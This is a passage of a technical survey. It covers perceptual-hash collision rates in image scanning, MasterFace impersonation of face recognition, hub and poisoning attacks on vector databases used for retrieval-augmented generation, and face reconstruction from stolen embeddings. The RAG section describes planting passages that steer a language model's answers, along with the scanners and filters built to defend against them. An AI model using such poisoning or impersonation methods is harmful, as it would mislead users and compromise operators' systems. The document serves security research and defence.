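$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,p.$$

CelebA's 202,599 portraits form 20.5 billion pairs. Twelve of those pairs collide, so the collision probability $p$ is about one in 1.7 billion. The effective hash length, $n'=-\log_2 p$, is the number of fair, independent bits that would collide equally often. For unblurred faces it is 30.7, so NeuralHash's 96 bits distinguish portraits about as well as 31 fair, independent bits would. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) gave 32 in the first version of their work.

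The effective length depends on the pictures as well as the hash. It falls to 26.0 for heavily blurred faces, and Dwyer's two collisions imply about 39 for ImageNet. Its precision also depends on how many collisions are found. With 12 collisions, the expected number could reasonably be anywhere from 6 to 21, so $p$ is uncertain by a factor of about two. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked that the formula predicted how collisions accumulated in the two most blurred sets. For the other faces, they tested it on a random 56 of the 96 bits, where collisions were common enough to count.

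They then used it to estimate how often portraits would collide in larger collections. Among 100 million unblurred portraits, 5.5 per cent would share a hash with at least one different portrait, compared with 0.06 per cent among a million. The same hash gives a higher rate in the larger collection because each picture there has a hundred times as many others to collide with.

### PhotoDNA at two thresholds

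PhotoDNA converts a picture into a list of 144 numbers from 0 to 255, 1,152 bits in total. Two pictures match if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. Microsoft has not published the threshold it uses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured Euclidean distances between the unblurred CelebA faces and used thresholds of 150 and 175. These are the ends of a range that Steinebach recommended in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) after tests at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany.

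| Threshold | False collisions | Images hashed before the first | Copies missed | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | about 131,000 | 24.1% | 34.2 bits |
| 175 | 32 | about 25,000 | 17.8% | 29.2 bits |

Raising PhotoDNA's threshold by a sixth finds a few more copies but multiplies the false matches by 32. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA confuses faces more often than NeuralHash does, although its hash is 12 times as long. This is partly because every hash within the threshold distance counts as a match. The values in its hash are also spread unevenly over their range. Steinebach measured an average value of 64 across 160,000 general photographs, whereas an even spread would give 127.5.

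Steinebach had found no false matches at either threshold when he compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with those 160,000, about 96 million comparisons in all. At the rate CelebA shows for a threshold of 175, one in about 640 million, that many comparisons would produce an average of 0.15 false matches. His result is therefore compatible with the later one, even before considering that his collection wasn't limited to faces. He also called his tests minimal compared with practical use and warned that large databases might need a lower threshold.

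### From a collection to a database

All these counts come from comparing every picture in a collection with every other. A scanning system instead compares a user's photographs with a fixed list of stored hashes, so a collision between two of the user's own photographs doesn't cause a false match. If the user has $n$ photographs and the list holds $M$ hashes, the expected number of false matches is $nMp$.

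If the list contained a million hashes of face pictures comparable to CelebA's, and a user had 10,000 photographs of faces, the expected number of false matches across the 10 billion comparisons would be about 5.85. Each photograph would have about a one in 1,700 chance of a false match, whereas Apple had assumed one in a million as its worst case.

Apple would have examined an account only after about 30 matches. If false matches are independent and 5.85 are expected, the chance of 30 or more is about 1.4 in a trillion, slightly above Apple's target of one in a trillion. The chance rises quickly as libraries grow. For a library of 20,000 such photographs, the expected number of false matches is 11.7, and the chance of 30 or more is about 5.5 in a million.

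However, photographs of the same people are not independent. About a third of the near-copies in CelebA had identical hashes. At that rate, a burst of 90 nearly identical shots of a child could produce 30 matches from one accidental collision. Only the second hash and the human reviewer could then prevent a false report.

The illustration also assumes that the stored pictures resemble the user's portraits as closely as CelebA portraits resemble one another. Apple's tests suggest that they do not. Apple reported three false matches among 100 million ordinary photographs and none among about 500,000 pictures from an adult pornography collection. At a rate of one in 1,700, that collection alone would have produced about 290 false matches. Apple did not publish the size of the database, but its test results are probably the better guide to an average photo library. The CelebA results indicate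 how much worse the hash could do on a library full of portraits.

### The disputed error rates

Apple promised an error rate below one in a trillion per account per year for the whole system, so collisions in NeuralHash alone do not disprove that figure. In 2024 Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote that large-scale use would produce too many false positives for the system to be workable. The 2026 version is more careful and accepts that requiring a minimum number of matches and human review can greatly reduce false reports.

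Apple told the two researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions. This confirms that the collisions are real, but they might occur at a different rate against a database of abuse images. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and the company has not disclosed what it is for. Apple updated it on Macs around the end of 2023, a year after dropping the scanning plan. The new version produced 12 false collisions on unblurred faces, as before, but more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

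PhotoDNA is usually said to have a false positive rate of at most one in 50 billion, a figure repeated in a 2023 European Commission report. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA and did not explain how he had arrived at the figure. Steinebach mentioned a lower rate, one in a trillion, attributed to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. He suspected that it mixed measurement with mathematical assumptions.

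Whether the CelebA results contradict the claimed rate of one in 50 billion depends on what that rate counts. If it counts false matches per comparison, the results don't contradict it at the stricter threshold, because one false match in 20 billion comparisons is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 4 billion and one in 800 billion. At the threshold of 175, the measured rate is about 80 times higher than the claimed rate.

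But the claim seems to be about the error rate per image. In 2008 Microsoft, Farid and the National Center agreed that a suitable hash should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion, and each image is compared with every stored hash. Against a million hashes of comparable faces, about one face photograph in 20,000 would match falsely at threshold 150, and one in 640 at threshold 175. For PhotoDNA to meet the 2008 requirement, the photographs it checks in practice would have to collide far less often than CelebA portraits.

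Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the shortfall differently, with false positive rates from one in 1,000 to more than one in 10. These rates aren't directly comparable with the requirement, because they are shares of pictures that collide with any other picture in a collection, including collections of up to 100 million. Both researchers consider the false positive rate that Meta reported for 2024, 0.12 per cent after appeals, to be in line with their estimates. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Meta's rate is presumably a share of the content it acted on, which is a tiny part of everything it scanned.

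According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), 594 researchers had signed an open letter by 1 December urging the EU to reject plans that could allow the scanning of private messages. They call detection by perceptual hash "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". The CelebA results support their claim about precision for portraits.

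### Missed copies and unfamiliar pictures

The miss rates should be read with more caution than the collisions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected NeuralHash to give identical hashes in at least 4,629 cases for unblurred faces, but it did so in 1,559. They report a miss rate of 64.7 per cent, although those two numbers give 66.3. They counted only exact matches and note that accepting near matches, which they believe Apple intended to do, would lower the rate. However, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) states that Apple's original design looked only for exact matches. In that paper's tests, accepting hashes that differed in up to a tenth of their bits wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless images.

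A bigger problem is that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count pairs of shots taken a moment apart together with filtered versions of one photograph. Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise the same image after resizing, cropping or re-encoding, so it may be working as intended when it gives two separate shots different hashes. The 64.7 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often NeuralHash would miss a true copy.

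The same difference may explain why they found that PhotoDNA missed 17.8 per cent of copies at threshold 175, when Steinebach had found that it missed less than 1 per cent. Steinebach made his copies by compressing and resizing known originals, whereas the CelebA pairs were celebrity pictures that had been duplicated in whatever ways such pictures usually are.

Neither team tested abuse material. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold it for help but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. CelebA is a narrow substitute because most of its pictures are frontal portraits and more than 70 per cent show white people. Many abuse images contain faces, but they may not be composed like portraits, and the hash is computed from the whole picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that real error rates may be somewhat lower.

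### Hash collisions and false match rates

The collision probability $p$ is analogous to the false match rate (FMR) in face recognition. NIST tests algorithms on border photographs at an FMR of one in a million, which corresponds to an effective length of 20 bits. NeuralHash's collision probability on CelebA portraits is one in 1.7 billion, about 1,700 times lower. NeuralHash needs a lower rate because uploading one library, as in the illustration, causes 10 billion comparisons, while searching for one face among 10 million strangers takes only 10 million.

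The pictures in a portrait database differ mainly in whose face they show, which makes the database hard for an image hash but well suited to a face network.

Grother's figures for Polish and Ghanaian men showed that an average hides large differences between groups in face recognition, and the same is true of perceptual hashing. With NeuralHash, sharp faces collide about 300 times as often as ImageNet pictures, and heavy blur raises the number of false collisions among faces from 12 to 270. A low overall rate measured on mixed photographs therefore understates the rate for someone who mostly photographs people.

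PhotoDNA's users, like the operator of a face search, can tighten the threshold if they get too many false matches. NeuralHash's threshold can't be tightened because it already requires all 96 bits to agree. A longer hash might help if the extra bits varied independently across faces, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that it would also reveal more about the picture.

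## MasterFaces: a few faces that match many people

Portraits collide in NeuralHash because their embeddings crowd together, which biases many of the hash's bits. Engineers train face networks to spread faces apart, but the faces are still spread unevenly. An attacker can exploit the crowded regions with a MasterFace, a computed face image that matches unusually many people. The attacker doesn't need to have a photograph of the person they impersonate, or even know who that person is.

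### Why one face can match many strangers

The false match rate (FMR) is an average, and some faces match far more strangers than others. An attacker who can choose which face to present will choose one that matches many people.

A face in the middle of a group can match everyone in it even if no two members match each other. Suppose $k$ embeddings of length 1 all have the same cosine $c$ with one another. The cosine between each of them and their average direction is

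$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}.$$

If the embeddings of 50 strangers have a cosine of 0.20 with one another, no two of the strangers match, because FaceNet's threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.38. But each embedding has a cosine of 0.46 with their average direction, so a face whose embedding lies in that direction matches all 50. If the embeddings were perpendicular, as randomly spread ones nearly are, that cosine would be only 0.14 and the face would match none of them.

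Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, mapped the embeddings of real faces and found that their MasterFaces lay in the dense regions. The eight faces from their main experiments were all male, probably because men made up more than three quarters of the collections they searched. Most looked like boys or old men. Few people of those ages appear in the training data, so the networks may be worse at telling them apart.

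### The first claims and the follow-up studies

Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues made the first MasterFaces in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020). ("Wolf" is an older term in biometrics for someone who easily passes as other people.) Their program generated realistic faces, measured how similar each was to the faces in a public collection, and kept varying the best ones. This took less than a day on an ordinary computer. Face recognition systems accepted these faces as other people in 6 to 35 per cent of comparisons, though at lenient thresholds that would also have accepted 1 to 3 per cent of ordinary strangers.

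Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, used a stricter threshold, with an FMR of about one in 1,000. On a FaceNet network, nine of their faces together matched 43.82 per cent of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, whereas nine random faces would match about 0.9 per cent. The search had used those same 5,749 people, which inflates the result. But when the researchers kept some people out of the search, a single face still matched about 17 per cent of them. They concluded that face-based authentication was "extremely vulnerable".

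Newer networks were much less vulnerable. Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, repeated the experiment on MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace, and nine master faces matched only 6.4 to 8.6 per cent of people. That is still seven to ten times as many as nine random faces would match.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the faces published in the first papers on six recent networks for which nobody had optimised them. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the average MasterFace matched between 0.01 and 0.31 per cent of people, and its scores were much like those of a random stranger. The faces did no better on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which both original teams had used in their searches, so the attack seems to have failed because of the unfamiliar networks rather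 than unfamiliar people.

These two results are compatible because Friedlander and colleagues' attacker knew the network and Terhörst and colleagues' did not. The 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When the target network differed from the attacker's in both design and training data, a MasterFace exceeded the normal false match rate in only 3 of 72 tests using one network and one collection. When both were the same, it did so in 16 of 36.

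Terhörst and colleagues also argued that the threat should shrink as networks improve. If a network separated everybody perfectly, the number of people the space could hold would grow exponentially with the embedding's length, but the number one MasterFace could match would grow only polynomially. They extrapolated this from embeddings of 3 to 10 numbers. The argument applies to a space filled evenly with people, so it leaves out the crowding that the attack exploits.

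### Buying access to the target's network

By 2022, a MasterFace seemed to be a threat only if the attacker knew the network. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) pointed out that an outsider can often learn enough about the network by buying access to it. Many operators send their users' photographs to a commercial service such as Amazon Rekognition, and customer lists or privacy notices often reveal which one. An attacker can open an account with the same service and compare public photographs with one another.

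This gives the attacker no access to the operator's account or to anyone enrolled there. The attacker has only 5 to 30 attempts against the target system and learns only whether each one succeeded. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' attacker could see confidence scores for the enrolled person.

The service returns confidence scores but no embeddings. Amazon doesn't publish the formula for its scores, but researchers have fitted a curve that converts them approximately into cosines. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine equals the inner product, and the inner products between the embeddings of enough photographs determine how those embeddings are arranged.

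### Why inner products fix the arrangement

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and is an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. The service returns a cosine of 0.50 between photographs A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0 between A and C, so the angles are 60, 30 and 90 degrees.

The attacker can draw A in any direction, such as (1, 0). B must lie 60 degrees away on either side, and the attacker picks (0.50, 0.87). C must then be at (0, 1), because no other arrow is both 90 degrees from A and 30 degrees from B. Starting A in another direction would rotate the whole drawing, and putting B on the other side would reflect it. Every drawing that fits the scores is therefore the true arrangement, possibly rotated, reflected or both.

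The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the true embeddings, so that the table of inner products is $S=A^{\top}A$. If $R$ is a rotation or reflection, then $R^{\top}R=I$ and

$$(RA)^{\top}(RA)=A^{\top}R^{\top}RA=A^{\top}A=S.$$

The scores are therefore the same for $A$ and $RA$. Conversely, any matrix $L$ of the same size with $L^{\top}L=S$ must equal $RA$ for some such $R$, so the attacker can calculate such an $L$ and recover $A$ up to a rotation or reflection. The attacker can add another photograph to the drawing using its scores against the first ones. If photograph D has a cosine of 0.71 with both A and C, it must lie at (0.71, 0.71).

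The attacker doesn't need to know $R$, because coverage depends only on the angles between embeddings. Suppose the system accepts two photographs as the same person when their embeddings are at most 50 degrees apart. A doesn't match B or C, but an arrow at 45 degrees is within 50 degrees of all three. If the drawing is rotated by 90 degrees, the best arrow moves to 135 degrees and covers the same three people.

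### Choosing the points that cover the most people

Paik and Hwang recovered the arrangement for photographs of 93,431 people from a public collection. They then looked for the few points that would together match the most people, a maximum coverage problem. Checking every combination would take far too long, so they grouped the embeddings into clusters, chose the cluster centre that covered the most people, set those people aside and repeated the step. A classical theorem guarantees that this greedy method covers at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 per cent) as many people as the best choice from the same candidates.

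To exploit a point in the embedding space, an attacker needs a picture whose embedding lands near it. Shmelkin and colleagues had difficulty producing such pictures in 2021. On one network, nine cluster centres covered about 92 per cent of people, but the best picture they could make from those centres matched only about 2 per cent. Paik and Hwang used a newer method of reconstructing a face from its embedding. Their faces for Amazon's service look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnicities.

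### The size of the gain

The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds against a person from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

| Network | FMR | Attempts | Random faces | MasterFaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.92 times |
| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.78 times |
| Amazon | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.57 times |
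| ElasticFace | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.17 times |
| ElasticFace | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.50 times |

Paik and Hwang report gains of 2.03 to 8.17 times at an FMR of one in 10,000 and 1.75 to 9.50 times at one in 100,000, across two collections and 5 to 30 attempts. These ranges cover both Amazon's service and ElasticFace, an open network. For Amazon alone, the gains were 2.03 to 3.13 times and 1.75 to 6.57 times. The attack on Amazon cost about $100, a one-time expense.

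Five attempts on Amazon's service at an FMR of one in 10,000 succeed about once in 700 cases instead of once in 2,000. Even with the largest gain, 9.50 times, the attacker succeeds only about once in 1,300 cases. The gains at the strictest threshold are based on very few matches. The gain of 1.75 times comes from a success rate of 0.014 per cent on a collection of 10,572 people, or one or two people. Paik and Hwang chose the search settings that gave the best results, so an attacker who couldn't check the outcome might do somewhat worse.

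The danger is greater when a system searches a gallery, because the attacker can succeed by matching anyone in it. The formula for accidental matches in a gallery also applies here, with the attack's success rate in place of the FMR. If an office door admits any of 1,000 employees and uses Amazon's service at an FMR of one in 10,000, an attacker trying five random faces would get in 39 per cent of the time, and one trying five MasterFaces 76 per cent.

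That threshold is too lenient for such a door. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the figures fall to 7 and 37 per cent. MasterFaces then succeed about as often at this threshold as random faces did at the looser one, which was ten times higher. The stricter threshold lowered the share of true pairs that Amazon's service recognised from 95.6 to 93.7 per cent on photographs taken many years apart.

Paik and Hwang also tested MasterFaces computed on their own network, without buying any scores. With 30 attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000, these MasterFaces did 3.6 to 6.4 times as well as random faces on three other open networks, and 1.6 to 1.7 times as well on Amazon's service. With five attempts on Amazon's service, they did slightly worse than random faces on one collection and better on the other. Terhörst and colleagues' finding therefore applies to the faces they tested, but not to every MasterFace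 on an unfamiliar network.

Paik and Hwang suggest that a service could make the arrangement harder to recover by adding random noise to its scores, but they didn't test this. They think the error in converting Amazon's scores to cosines already explains why the attack worked less well there than on open networks. They submitted image files and did not attack any system in use, so a liveness check might have stopped the attack.

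### Hubs in vector databases

Any nearest-neighbour search can have the same weakness. Software that answers questions from a company's documents, for example, often uses retrieval-augmented generation. It stores an embedding of each passage in a vector database, retrieves the passages nearest to the question, and gives them to a language model as background. An attacker who plants a hub in the database can get the same passage into the answers to many unrelated questions.

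The centre of the data is a good place for a hub. Suppose the coordinates of the stored vectors vary independently, and the typical squared distance from a vector to the centre is 1. The typical squared distance between two vectors is then 2, so a vector planted at the centre is closer to most of the others than they are to one another. With many dimensions, these distances also vary little from vector to vector, so hardly any genuine vector lies close enough to the centre to match as many others as the planted one.

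Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) exploit this empty region in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, and call the method the Black-Hole attack. They added planted vectors equal to about 1 per cent of the database. When all of these were near the overall centre, they made up roughly 30 per cent of the top ten results. Real collections divide into topics, and a passage on the right topic can be closer to a question than the overall centre is. Spreading the planted vectors over the centres of separate clusters raised their share to about 80 per cent. In the most successful setting, the attack affected 94.4 per cent of queries.

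One per cent is not a small intrusion, since in a database of 500,000 items it means 5,000 planted ones. Li and colleagues considered four levels of access:

- The attacker can export the whole database.
- The attacker can export part of it. A tenth of the vectors was enough for more than half of the full effect.
- The attacker can't read the database but knows which embedding model it uses, and computes the centres from public collections of questions.
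- The attacker adds vectors to a public dataset with ready-made embeddings and waits for others to download it.

The third level works because questions from different collections tend to lie in similar regions of the embedding space, away from the stored passages. In every case, the attacker supplies the vector along with the content. If the operator instead computes all embeddings from the content, the attacker must find a text or picture whose embedding lands in the right place.

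An image can also be altered so that it matches many unrelated captions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on multimodal retrieval, in which captions and images share one embedding space and a caption retrieves the nearest image. Zhang and colleagues altered one image using 100 randomly chosen captions. It then came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, most of which had nothing to do with it. As Habler and colleagues describe such attacks, the attacker can add an item, sample typical queries and use the same embedding model.

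### Can a database screen items on entry?

Habler and colleagues use a scanner to look for hubs already in the database. It runs many varied queries and counts how often each item appears in the results. It also checks whether an item appears for unrelated topics, since a normal passage mostly matches queries about its own topic. The scanner found 90 per cent of planted hubs when it could flag 0.2 per cent of all items, and every planted hub when it could flag 0.4 per cent. In a database of a million items, that means inspecting 2,000 to 4,000.

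A planted hub can do damage until the next scan, so Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply a similar count before a document becomes searchable. They keep about 5,600 sample queries and calculate how many would return the new document among their top ten results. They quarantine any document that would appear for about four or more. In their main tests, this caught every effective hub, held back about 1 per cent of ordinary documents, and added about 3 per cent to the time needed to store a document. It caught 91 per cent of a harder set, in which the hubs were actual strings of words, though unreadable.

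The filter also quarantined 86 per cent of natural hubs, the 1 per cent of genuine documents that queries retrieve most often. A count of this kind doesn't distinguish popular documents from planted ones, so somebody would have to check where each flagged document came from. The overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent understates the inconvenience, because the hubs are the documents users need most.

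The two teams disagree about whether to count separately for each topic. Habler and colleagues report that scans limited to one topic found every targeted hub that a scan of the whole database had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from topic-by-topic checks with any of five embedding models. Their explanation is that text embeddings tend to lie in a narrow cone, so a document that moves closer to one topic's queries usually moves closer to many others as well. They accept that a topic far from the rest could be an exception. Cisco's scanner caught everything in their data with or without topics, so their test could not have shown an advantage.

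They designed their filter for documents that answer many queries and excluded attacks on a single query. Their second paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), showed that an attacker who knew the filter could place ten documents around one question, each unremarkable on its own, and take all ten top results. When the documents repeated a false claim in ordinary prose, a language model gave that claim as its answer for 88 per cent of the targeted questions.

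Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter given only the documents and sample queries can reliably stop this attack. Ten planted documents on a narrow subject look just like a legitimate upload on it. Even a classifier trained on thousands of examples caught only 4.2 per cent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A detector also given the questions people actually asked caught all of them at the same false alarm rate, but it can work only after the documents are in the database. Checking who supplied each document would avoid the problem, if the operator has a way to do it.

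MasterFaces are harder to screen for, because the attacker presents them as queries and never enrols them. An operator could compare each query with a set of strangers and refuse any face that matched too many. But each of the five MasterFaces for Amazon's service matched only about 0.03 per cent of people, three times the average at that threshold. Ordinary differences between groups can be larger, as Grother's figures for Polish and Ghanaian men show. A screen strict enough to stop these MasterFaces would probably turn away many genuine users.

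## Recovering a face from its stored embedding

Unlike a MasterFace, which lets an attacker in as whoever it happens to match, a stolen template lets an attacker target a particular person and perhaps find out what that person looks like. Operators often store templates instead of photographs to protect privacy, and some laws encourage this, but it protects people only if nobody can turn a template back into a face. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites a Chinese rule that forbids organisations to keep raw face images without consent or a legal duty, and directs them to use extracted features instead.

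### Why an embedding is not a one-way code

An attacker can tell whether their guesses at a face are improving by measuring the distance between each guess's embedding and the stolen template. A cryptographic hash gives no such feedback, because even a nearly correct input produces an unrelated code.

Someone who steals an embedding can reconstruct the person's face, but not the original photograph. Training keeps the details that help to tell people apart and discards others, such as background and lighting, so many photographs of one person have nearly the same embedding. The thief can make up the discarded details and still get the face.

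### Two ways to rebuild a face

The first way is to train a generator. The attacker runs public photographs through the face network, which gives pairs of embeddings and photographs, and trains a second network to go from the embedding back to the photograph. Write $f$ for the face network, $G$ for the generator and $e=f(x)$ for the embedding of a photograph $x$. A simple version of the training loss is

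$$\|f(G(e))-e\|^2+\lambda\|G(e)-x\|^2.$$

The first term is small when the face network gives the reconstruction the right embedding. The second is small when the reconstruction resembles the photograph pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. Once trained, the generator can reconstruct the faces of people who were not in its training photographs.

The second way is to search. The attacker starts from an average face, changes it, and keeps the changes that bring its embedding closer to the target. If a slightly wider jaw raises the cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.23 and a narrower one lowers it to 0.17, the attacker keeps the wider jaw and tries another change. The search has to be limited to plausible faces, because one that could alter any pixel would probably end at an adversarial example, an image that matches the target embedding without showing the right face.

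Researchers were reconstructing faces from embeddings soon after FaceNet appeared. *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* generated faces from a recognition network's features, and *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) trained a generator to invert templates, including FaceNet's. The results were blurry but not useless. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), reports how accurately FaceNet judges whether two photographs show the same person. Its accuracy was 92.5 per cent when one photograph in each matching pair was replaced with a reconstruction from the 2017 generator, compared with 99.7 per cent for genuine photographs.

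Newer attacks start from a model that can already generate realistic faces. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tests both trained generators and searches on general image encoders, which can also hold information about identity.

### What a diffusion model can draw from a leaked embedding

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, assumed an attacker who holds one leaked embedding. The attacker can submit pictures to the network that produced that embedding and read the resulting embeddings, but doesn't know the network's parameters or training photographs.

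Their generator was a public diffusion model that draws a person from an embedding, but only one made by the model's own face network. They therefore trained only a small network to translate the target's embeddings into that form. They trained it on about 63,000 public portraits and tested it on 1,000 portraits of people who were not in the training data. Drawing one face took less than three seconds.

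The reconstructed faces were tested on four other face networks, each with a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100. When the embeddings came from an ordinary recognition network, MobileFace accepted 99.2 per cent of the reconstructions as the right person, ElasticFace 93.8, ArcFace 76.1 and GhostFaceNet 65.7. None of the four had produced the embeddings, so the reconstructions must contain something of the person's face and not just a pattern that suits one network. However, the threshold is very lenient compared with the one used in border tests, which is 10,000 times stricter.

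Han and colleagues also attacked four systems promoted as protecting privacy, which disguise the photograph before the network sees it, for example by removing some of its frequency components. The four test networks accepted between 67.6 and 84.4 per cent of the reconstructions on average. The attack uses only the embedding, which is still good enough to recognise people despite the disguise. An earlier attack had reached only 20 and 28 per cent on two of these systems, which might have made them look safe.

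Splitting each template between servers gives limited protection, evidently because embeddings contain a lot of redundancy. When the attacker had less than 30 per cent of the numbers in an embedding, ArcFace still accepted 32.5 per cent of the reconstructions.

Cloaking a photograph with Fawkes before enrolling it helped more. MobileFace still accepted 97 per cent of the faces rebuilt from cloaked photographs, but GhostFaceNet accepted only 19 per cent. The cloak shifts the embedding, so the generator presumably produces a face that is partly wrong.

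### The same network or a different one

Han and colleagues' figures all come from networks other than the one attacked. Shen, Gan and Xia tested both the attacked network and others, at a stricter threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000. They trained a generator on ArcFace templates, with separate parts for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin. They compared each reconstruction with the photograph used to make the template and with other photographs of the same person. The table gives the share accepted on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and on AgeDB, which has large age differences between photographs of one person.

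| Network checking the face | LFW, same photograph | LFW, another photograph | AgeDB, same photograph | AgeDB, another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 33.0% |
| ElasticFace | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 24.9% |
| AdaFace | 86.0% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 8.3% |
| FaceNet | 80.7% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 14.3% |

A thief who returns to the system that leaked the template encounters the same network and the same enrolled photograph, so the first row's 99.9 and 99.1 per cent apply. At another company, the photograph would be different and the network probably would be too. The reconstructed face still works more often than not in that case on LFW, but mostly fails on AgeDB. Some genuine photographs would also fail on AgeDB, though the paper gives no figures for them.

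The attack assumes no access to ArcFace's gradients. But the training loss in the formula above includes the distance between the original template and the reconstruction's template, and reducing that distance usually means following gradients through the face network. The results may therefore be closer to those of a white-box attack than the assumption suggests.

Razzhigaev and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less access, who sees only the similarity score between a submitted picture and the enrolled person, never an embedding. The attacker searches by combining standard patterns of facial variation, which keeps the candidates face-like, and needs about 40,000 queries per face. When reconstructions made from ArcFace's scores replaced photographs in LFW pairs, ArcFace classified 99.78 per cent of the pairs correctly, almost the same as with genuine photographs. FaceNet classified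 92.2 per cent correctly, compared with 99.2 per cent for genuine photographs and about 50 per cent for guessing.

The gap between those two results grows if the search continues. The ArcFace score keeps rising, while the FaceNet similarity levels off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and may then fall. By that point the search seems to be fitting ArcFace's peculiarities instead of the person's face.

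### Would a person recognise the face?

A face-matching system can therefore accept an image that doesn't show what the person looks like, as Amazon's service did with Kim and colleagues' images. Shen and colleagues found the same problem with earlier inversion methods, which produced faces that passed automated matching but had visibly different eyes or mouths.

They tested their reconstructions with an online questionnaire. Each question showed a reconstructed face and four photographs, including the original, and asked which photograph matched. Across 156 valid responses, participants chose correctly 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. However, the three wrong options were random pictures from LFW, so participants could often have ruled them out by sex, age, skin colour or hair alone. A harder test would use lookalikes, or ask people whether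 they recognised somebody they knew.

Even a rough likeness can do harm by narrowing the search for an anonymous user. A thief may not need to reconstruct the face at all, since Han and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred sex, age and race directly from embeddings. The thief can also run named photographs from the internet through the same network and look for the one whose embedding is nearest to the stolen one. This is an ordinary face search, so it is as accurate as the network.

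### What a hash reveals about a picture

The same reasoning applies to perceptual hashes, though NeuralHash gives an attacker only 96 bits. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from those bits alone which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture showed. It was right 4.34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. The hash therefore reveals little about most pictures, but accuracy was much higher for a few kinds of object, reaching 52 per cent.

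Microsoft said that PhotoDNA's much longer hash "cannot be used to recreate an image", but Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* showed that a trained generator could produce thumbnail-quality copies, with rough body shapes and faces. The generator adds some of what appears in these copies. PhotoDNA works on a greyscale copy of the picture, yet the reconstructions are in colour, and a generator trained only on celebrity portraits tends to put faces into whatever it draws. Deryck and colleagues provide better evidence that the hash itself contains the shapes, because they recovered them by optimisation from a mathematical description of PhotoDNA.

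Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, inverted PhotoDNA, NeuralHash, PDQ and aHash with a generator trained on 1,000 celebrity portraits, using a graphics card from 2015. Their example reconstructions have the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. They scored each reconstruction by hashing it and its original and counting the matching bits. Two unrelated hashes match on about half their bits, although they interpret a 50 per cent match as half of the image's features being correct. Measured with PDQ, the faces rebuilt from NeuralHash matched the originals on 53 per cent of bits, barely above chance, and those rebuilt from PhotoDNA matched on 61 per cent.

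Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They trained generators on portraits and on varied images of animals and vehicles, and measured the structural similarity between reconstructions and originals.

| Hash | Length | Portraits | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 0.57 | 0.41 |
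| PDQ | 256 bits | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Madden and colleagues recovered nothing meaningful from the varied pictures, even after converting them to black and white. The portraits came out better because portraits are alike, so a generator that draws a typical face is already partly right. Even the best reconstructions, which came from PhotoDNA hashes, could not be matched to the real faces. The researchers argue that Athalye overlooked this.

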